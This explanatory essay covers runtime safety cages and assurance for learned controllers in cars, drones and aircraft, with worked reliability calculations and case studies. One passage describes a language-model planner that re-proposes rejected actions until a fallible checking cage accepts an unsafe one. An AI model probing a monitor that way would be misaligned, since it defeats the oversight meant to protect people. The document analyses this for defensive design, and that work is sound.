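A stable controller can still be unsafe. For example, a drone may reliably return to its target height but touch the ground on the way. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) therefore starts from the forbidden states and uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute where the machine can still avoid them.

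The model includes an unknown disturbance d(x) for everything the equations leave out. A Gaussian process learns a range for this disturbance at each state, and the software computes the safe set for the worst disturbance in that range. As in the Simplex architecture, a safe action takes over only at the boundary of that set. The set usually grows as data narrow the range.

Suppose the brakes of the car in the running example deliver between 60 and 100 percent of what the controller commands. In the worst case, full braking slows the car at 3 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car must keep 67 metres from the obstacle. If measurements narrow the range to between 90 and 100 percent, 44 metres is enough.

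If the brakes overheat and deliver only 80 percent of their normal force, the car needs 50 metres to stop, but its safe set is still based on 44. To catch such errors, Fisac and colleagues' software keeps comparing the model with what the machine does. If a light touch of the brakes at 60 metres produces less deceleration than the model allows, the software treats its safe set as unreliable and imposes the safe action immediately, while there is still room to stop.

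The check can work because the disturbance doesn't change instantly. If the measured disturbance is strictly inside its range, it must remain there for at least

Δt = (distance to the edge of the range) / [(L_d + L_D) × C]

where L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and its range change from state to state, and C limits how fast the state itself changes. With a distance of 0.4 m/s², a combined rate of 0.5 m/s² per metre and a top speed of 2 m/s, the model stays valid for at least 0.4 seconds. This treats position as the only thing that matters, but it shows what the check buys: a short warning, whose length depends on constants that someone must know.

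The guarantee is partly worst-case and partly probabilistic. The machine never breaks its constraints if the true disturbance lies within its estimated range at the critical states. The Gaussian process makes that condition likely but not certain.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a real quadrotor that was learning by reinforcement learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The safety analysis treated the aircraft as a point mass. The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without crashing. When the researchers switched on a fan that the model had never encountered, the aircraft backed away from the disturbed air. Without the check on the model, the same gust could drive it into the ground even with the worst-case safety controller running. This is the paper's most useful result because it shows a guarantee failing and a remedy working on the same hardware. However,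 the researchers tested only one disturbance in one laboratory, and the result doesn't show how the method would handle a disturbance too sudden to give any warning.

### GoSafe

Watching the state during a trial can also help a search over settings. SafeOpt can't get past a band of unsafe settings because it treats each trial as impossible to interrupt. But a safety cage can interrupt a bad trial, as it does when the car's gentle braking starts too late.

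Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, build this into the search. Their safe set contains pairs, each a controller setting and a starting state from which it is safe. The search has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt from the usual starting state, until it can neither enlarge the safe settings nor improve on the best one.
2. Start trials from other states, to learn from where the known settings can recover.
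3. Try settings from anywhere in the range, including possibly unsafe ones. If the state reaches the border of the set learned in stage 2, switch to a setting known to be safe from there.

When a new setting completes its trial without a switch, it becomes a foothold, and the search returns to stage 1 to explore around it. A setting whose trial was interrupted might still be good, so the software may retry it once the set of recoverable states has grown.

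The safety guarantee is the same as SafeOpt's and relies on the same assumption about norms. The search finds the best setting overall only if that setting's path never touches the border of the largest recoverable set that can be learned. A controller that swings widely but harmlessly would trigger the switch every time, so the search would never find it.

Baumann and colleagues tuned two controller gains for a real pendulum on a rotating arm. After 20 trials of SafeOpt and 100 of stage 2, the search interrupted most of its global trials, but it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several complete runs. The team also tried a search that only discouraged violations, giving it a longer length-scale so that it would explore faster. It found a similar controller in 28 trials in one run, dropping the pole ten times, and in 18 trials in another,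 dropping it seven times. Ten falls may be preferable to a hundred extra trials for a pendulum, but failures would matter more for the accelerators or patients in the earlier sections, where the extra trials would be the better choice.

### How the cost grows

Most of these tests involve two state variables or slightly more, because the grid for checking V grows exponentially with the number of variables, as do the grids for SafeOpt and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. With 100 points per variable, six variables need a trillion points. Berkenkamp and colleagues identify this growth as the obstacle to handling larger machines and suggest refining the grid only where necessary. They also point out that the check needn't run in real time, because the machine can safely keep using its old controller in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues hope to split large systems into small, loosely connected ones.

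Random sampling doesn't require a grid, but a fixed number of samples covers the state space more sparsely as the number of variables grows. *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019) checked a learned safe set for a two-variable pendulum with 5,000 simulated samples, equivalent to a grid with 71 points per variable. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used 5,000 samples for its initial estimate of a four-variable region of attraction, equivalent to a grid with about eight points per variable. The paper describes the result as not statistically significant.

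### Neural networks as certificates

A neural network can represent a complicated function of many variables without a grid. Researchers therefore train networks, often alongside the controller, to serve as Lyapunov or barrier functions, and call them neural certificates. Training penalises the network at sampled states where the required condition fails, for example where a barrier function falls too fast.

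A penalty of zero means that the condition holds at the samples, and a certificate has to hold everywhere. Suppose the condition is that some quantity m(x) must not be negative. At two samples 0.1 apart, m is 0.05. If m can change by 2 per unit, halfway between them it could be

0.05 − 2 × 0.05 = −0.05

so the certificate may be false there although training found nothing wrong. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, warns of the same problem for learned components in general: similar inputs can lead to very different outputs, so one can't assume that a region is uniformly safe.

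The usual remedy is a loop in which a verifier searches for a state that breaks the condition and a learner adds that state to its training data. The loop repeats until the verifier finds a proof or runs out of time. The simplest check needs about L/c grid points per variable, where L is the Lipschitz constant and c is the precision. With L = 2 and c = 0.05, that is 40 points for one variable and about 4 billion for six.

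### Checking a certificate during operation

A machine visits only a small fraction of its possible states in its lifetime. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking the certificate only at states just ahead of the machine instead of everywhere. With the same grid spacing, checking along a path of length one takes 40 points whether the state has one variable or six.

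Nobody knows the exact path in advance, so the monitor works with a cone of possibilities. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the present state.
2. It computes every state that the machine could reach within a chosen time, using the limits on the control input. It doesn't need access to the controller.
3. If no unsafe state lies in this cone, the machine carries on.
4. Otherwise, it searches between the present state and the unsafe one for a point on the certificate's boundary. Around that point the network is a simple linear function, so the monitor can check the barrier condition quickly there and in the neighbouring linear pieces inside the cone.
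5. If the condition fails anywhere, the monitor raises a warning and a fallback can take over.

Suppose the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds and the fallback takes 4 seconds to complete, as full braking does from 20 m/s. Each check must then cover the next 4.2 seconds, because the check takes up to 0.1 seconds to run and the next result may take another 0.1 seconds to arrive. By the theorem, if every check finishes within 0.1 seconds and the cone contains all possible states, a positive result guarantees that the certificate's condition holds along the machine's path for the next 4 seconds.

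The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. Checking the whole certificate in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had returned no result after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, for every network and for horizons of up to 20 seconds.

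Within six seconds, the verifier showed that the certificate for a fourth network, with 16 layers, was false. In 323 runs from random starting states, the monitor found a fault in 5 when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A false certificate can evidently hold along most short stretches of a path. This is the argument for checking locally, but it also means that the certificate may be unsound even if the monitor finds no fault.

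The theorem holds only if every check finishes on time, which an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish. Henzinger and colleagues say that computation can build up when the machine operates near the certificate's boundary, so a fallback may come too late. The cone also comes from a model of the satellite, so an unmodelled push would cause errors in this monitor, just as the fan did in the quadrotor's safety controller.

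This monitor has been tested on a simulated satellite and the 2026 map-exploration method on recorded terrain, but no tests of either on a physical machine have been published. The recent hardware results described earlier used different methods. The F-16 flights relied on a safe set computed from a model of the aircraft rather than one enlarged by experiment, and the 2026 pendulum trials by Tokmak and colleagues enlarged a set of settings rather than a set of states.

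## What a safety cage contributes to a safety case

Before a car or an aircraft with a learned controller enters service, somebody has to decide that it is safe enough. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe how engineers build one. The engineers start with claims that name the losses to avoid and how often each would be tolerable, then collect evidence about the system and its development, and construct an argument from the evidence to the claims. A finished argument about one component can serve as evidence in the case for the whole machine.

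*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses the top-level claim that the system, within its defined scope, will work as intended without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The proof of the stopping-distance rule supports only a small part of such a claim, and only if the sensor readings are right and the brakes work as assumed. The rest of the safety case has to provide evidence that both conditions hold and address every other way the car could hurt someone.

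### The argument for checking the network less strictly

Since Heckemann and colleagues proposed safety cages for cars in 2011, the argument for them has been that a simple cage can meet the strict requirements while the complicated function inside it gets ordinary checks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) likewise presents safety monitors as a way to reduce the assurance burden of machine-learned parts. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the run-time layer limits the learned controller's authority to situations where the safety conditions hold, but doesn't make the controller verifiable.

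The argument has four premises, and each can be false while the other three are true.

| Premise | A case in which it is false |
|---|---|
| The rules cover every relevant hazard | The network drifts out of its lane, and the cage checks only the gap ahead |
| The cage acts in time | The motorway cage orders full braking 16 metres from a stopped obstacle, when the car needs 25 |
| The cage doesn't share the network's faults | Both use a radar that overstates the gap |
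| The cage's own interventions are safe | The cage brakes hard for a metal bridge with a lorry close behind |

Where a premise is false, the cage gives no reason to relax the checks on the network for that hazard.

### What the standards allow

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest and ordinary quality management below A. It lets engineers split a requirement between two parts. A grade D requirement can become two grade B requirements, or grade D for one part and ordinary quality management for the other. A cage around a network fits the second pattern, with the cage taking grade D. The cage must then be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the engineers must show that the two parts are sufficiently independent. ISO published its guidance on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below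 a full international standard.

Aviation has a similar trade. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggested that a system needing Level A assurance, the highest, could combine a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as current, describes an architecture in which run-time assurance is an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or not developed to aerospace standards. It sets requirements for finding the safe boundaries, for the run-time system's coverage, and for the design assurance of the run-time components. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, discussed the reasoning behind the revision while it was under way. The title then mentioned only unmanned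 aircraft, but the published title dropped that restriction.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. This issue is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and it does not cover fully autonomous systems.

Much of the industry's work on certification has concentrated on the network rather than the system around it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Renault and Thales, among others, names seven main challenges. It considers the wider system under only one, resilience.

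### Replacing the network without redoing the case

The proof of the stopping-distance rule still holds after any retraining of the network. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which the guarantees of other cages also hold. The network must be able to reach the actuators only through the cage, and engineers must have certified the fallback in advance. There must also be a high probability that the complete set of actions the cage would accept at any moment contains no unsafe action. The chance of a violation then has the same upper limit for every network, even one that an attacker swaps in halfway through a run.

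The condition on the complete set rules out a common design, in which the cage tests one proposed action at a time with a fallible check, such as a learned critic or a random simulation. Suppose such a cage wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5 percent of the time. A planner built on a language model will often respond to a rejection by proposing something else, even without malicious intent. If all its proposals are unsafe and the cage's errors are independent, the chance that the cage accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent, after ten proposals and 92 percent after 50. The stopping-distance rule avoids this problem because it sets one limit on acceleration, which stays the same however many requests the network makes.

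Small risks also add up over time. If the set has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unsafe action at each step, and the cage makes ten decisions a second, the upper limit on the total risk reaches 3.6 percent after an hour. For a rule that uses only fixed arithmetic, all of this statistical risk comes from estimating the state. The safety case for the car therefore needs a bound on the errors in gap and speed that holds for a whole journey, not just for each reading.

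Wan and colleagues also prove that no cage can be both safe and unobstructive if its sensors can't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 51 metres from the obstacle. Coasting for another tenth of a second is safe if the road allows braking of 5 m/s², but not if it allows only 4, because the car would then need 50 metres to stop and have 49. If the sensors can't distinguish the two roads, a cage that permits coasting at most 1 percent of the time on the slippery road also permits it at most 1 percent of the time on the dry one, where coasting is safe.

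### The two-channel calculation

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to quantify what a simple second system adds. One of them had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

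They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. Their result is

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ P(the complex channel fails) × P(the simple channel is imperfect)

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple channel has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

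Both channels can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. We conservatively assume that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is fixed when engineers build it, and a later failure of the complex channel doesn't change that. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

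A safety cage greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 takes about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure. Showing that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The rest of the evidence comes from analysing the simple channel.

The one in 100 is the assessors' probability that the channel is imperfect, given its specification, proofs and tests, not the rate at which it fails. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a probability. They chose one in 100 for their example because it was very conservative.

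A single failure in final testing disproves the claim that a monitor is perfect. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving tests let through at least 24 percent of crashes in normal traffic, so the calculation gives it no credit. Any credit for the crashes it did prevent has to come from testing the monitor and the network together.

Whether the claim holds also depends on its scope. The motorway cage in the running example may be perfect at keeping a car from hitting a moving vehicle ahead under stated conditions, but it is not perfect at keeping the car from hitting a stopped obstacle.

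A neural network is a poor candidate for the simple channel. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that failures of machine-learned models are too easy to find for anyone to believe that a perfect model exists for a real application. An AI-based checking layer, like Waymo's, would therefore need a different argument.

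### Why two measured failure rates don't multiply

Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 emergencies when tested separately will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent. Experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume independence, because some situations are hard for every program.

Suppose one emergency in 100 happens at night in heavy rain. In those, each system fails one time in ten, and in all others neither ever fails. Each then has a measured failure rate of one in 1,000. But both fail together in

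0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of emergencies, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate from multiplication, even though the two systems fail independently of each other within the rainy emergencies. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. Testing each system alone gives no estimate of it.

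Rain has no such effect on the two-channel result, because it can't turn a perfect program into an imperfect one. But the assessors' doubts about the two channels can still be linked. If they see the complex channel fail, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, in which case the simple channel could be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels, so improving either channel can't bring the total below C. With C at one in 100,000, the total in their example doubles to about two in 100,000. UK nuclear assessors use the same figure as a floor, because they think some doubt about common causes always remains.

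Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that the complex channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90 percent confident that the other channel's chance of being imperfect is below one in 10,000, they can be 85 percent confident that both channels fail together less than once in 100 million demands. The doubts don't have to be independent, but here they add up to 15 percent, which is a lot for a safety case.

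### Faults that the cage shares

A car's controller acts all the time, not only on demand, so the calculation for a cage uses rates:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P

Here F is how often the network would cause a dangerous failure, P is the probability that the cage is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the network and the cage share, such as a sensor.

Suppose the network would cause a crash once in 1,000 hours and P, the probability that the cage is imperfect, is one in 100. Multiplying these gives one crash in 100,000 hours. If the shared radar misses an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, that adds ten crashes in 100,000 hours, for a total of 11. Making P a hundred times smaller would reduce the total only from 11 to about 10. Giving the cage a second, different sensor would reduce it far more. Uber's test car in Tempe had a braking system with its own radar, but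 the company had switched it off.

Littlewood and Rushby expect M to be much smaller than F, and think good design can make it small. That expectation is reasonable for an aircraft's fuel gauges, but harder to accept for a car whose controller and cage both depend on the same neural network to detect pedestrians.

For this reason, designers normally forbid a safety monitor to use the learned component's outputs, but the resulting simple monitors often perform poorly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the monitor use those outputs and derive conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. The team includes Lui Sha, who made the original case for Simplex.

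### Needless interventions

The cage's mistakes in the other direction need a sum of their own. A monitored system acts needlessly at a rate of at most

M₂ + F₂ × P₂

where M₂ covers shared parts, P₂ is the probability that the cage is imperfect in this respect, and F₂ is how often it would act needlessly if it were. The network's failure rate doesn't appear, so a better network does nothing to reduce this risk.

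Suppose the network would cause only one crash in ten million hours, and the cage cuts this to one in a billion. But suppose there is also a one in 100 chance that a fault makes the cage brake needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in 100 of these stops leads to a rear-end crash. That adds 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 expected crashes per hour, or one in ten million hours, so the car is no safer than it was without the cage.

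Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which a needless intervention did serious harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft's monitoring software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data from a failed data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the software reset the bus, and the main cockpit displays went blank during the recovery. The monitor met its specification, so a proof of its code would not have revealed the mistake of using the roll rate as a sign of a broken bus.

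Efforts to avoid false alarms can also suppress a necessary warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A fault kept the controlling computer from sending commands to the fuel pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, probably because the computers had better data and would raise fewer false alarms. The backup therefore depended on a judgement about the health of the system it backed up.

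Littlewood and Rushby conclude that designers should take a monitor's rules from the safety case rather than from the software's requirements. The A340's safety case would surely have specified how fuel should be distributed among the tanks. A monitor that checked this distribution could have raised the alarm early in the flight, and a false alarm would only have sent the pilots to a checklist.

### A neural-network wingman

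In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) searched systematically for hazards that a filter does not cover. They analysed a planned test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. A barrier-function filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence. An older device, the envelope protection monitor, hands control to a safety pilot on board if quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack leave their limits.

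In this method, analysts start from unacceptable losses and list the hazards that could lead to them. Then, for every signal in the system, they ask what would happen if it were wrong, missing, too early, too late or too long.

| Hazard | Does the filter cover it? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Too close to another aircraft or the ground | Only for the lead aircraft | Safety pilot for other traffic, a minimum altitude for the ground |
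| Loss of control | No | Envelope monitor and safety pilot |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Yes | Safety pilot |
| A manoeuvre violent enough to harm the pilot or aircraft | No, though its own commands must stay within limits | Envelope monitor and safety pilot |
| Loss of test data | No | Checks on the recorder |
| Failure to carry out the planned test | No, and a needless intervention can cause it | Planning and training |

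The filter fully covers one of the six hazards and part of another. Hobbs and colleagues also list four "soft" constraints, which the network learns in training but the filter doesn't enforce. One is to stay 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the last minute, because the leader's jet wash can cause a loss of control. The filter doesn't account for jet wash, so in steering away from a collision it could send the aircraft into it. The safety pilot has to watch for this, and one requirement is that the pilot knows the filter doesn't protect against it.

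Several other entries concern the filter's inputs and outputs. The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports, so one bad report can mislead all three. Only the people on board have an independent source, the view out of the window. The filter itself could send a speed command in feet per second to a device that expects knots, take too long over a calculation, or come back on when the aircraft is already too close to the leader for any command to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues address these problems with requirements such as plausibility checks on values, a shared clock and a warning before anyone switches the filter on.

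This analysis concerns a test flight in daylight and good weather. The safety pilot appears in four of the six rows of the table, but an operational drone would have nobody on board. The team later used the results in an assurance case. The 2024 F-16 flights tested a similar filter, but with a human pilot instead of the network.

### NASA's flight tests

In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe NASA's flight tests of a broader run-time system on a drone with eight rotors. The system monitored obstacles, the battery, satellite navigation, the pilot's radio link, the geofence and signs that the drone might go out of control. It could command the autopilot to hover, fly to an assigned landing place or land at once. If several hazards arose together, the most urgent response took priority.

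In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In 54 more flights, up to October 2023, it could control the drone. The test range was empty, so the researchers added virtual buildings and crowds to the drone's map. On one flight, the system twice ordered the drone to hover when it was within 50 feet of a virtual building, and once ordered it to return to the landing place as it approached a crowd. The system then ordered an immediate landing when the drone was in a narrow gap between two buildings and above a dense crowd.

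That last order followed the priority list correctly. Landing on a crowd may still be better than falling on it, but the flights couldn't show whether it is, because the researchers weren't evaluating what happened after each order and the pilot took back control within seconds.

The system also had no fallback controller of its own. It supervised a commercial autopilot, not a learned controller, and relied on that same autopilot to carry out its commands, so it could not have intervened if the autopilot had failed. Ancel and colleagues say that a full version would include an independent, highly assured controller for this case. To avoid losing the drone, they never disabled the autopilot or the motors in flight. Instead, they raised the assumed risk of losing control by entering a strong wind in the software.

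On another flight, the system was about to react to a virtual building when a weak telemetry signal triggered the autopilot's own failsafe, which started flying the drone to a landing site. Two safety functions that command different maneuvers can interfere with each other, and NASA made coordinating them a subject of its next tests.

The monitors produced results at least once a second, and the autopilot executed commands almost immediately in nearly all cases. This is good evidence that the software did what its designers specified. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards did not allow full validation, which would require showing that the specification is right for a real city. The drone received exact outlines of the virtual buildings before take-off, so the flights didn't test whether it could detect a real building.
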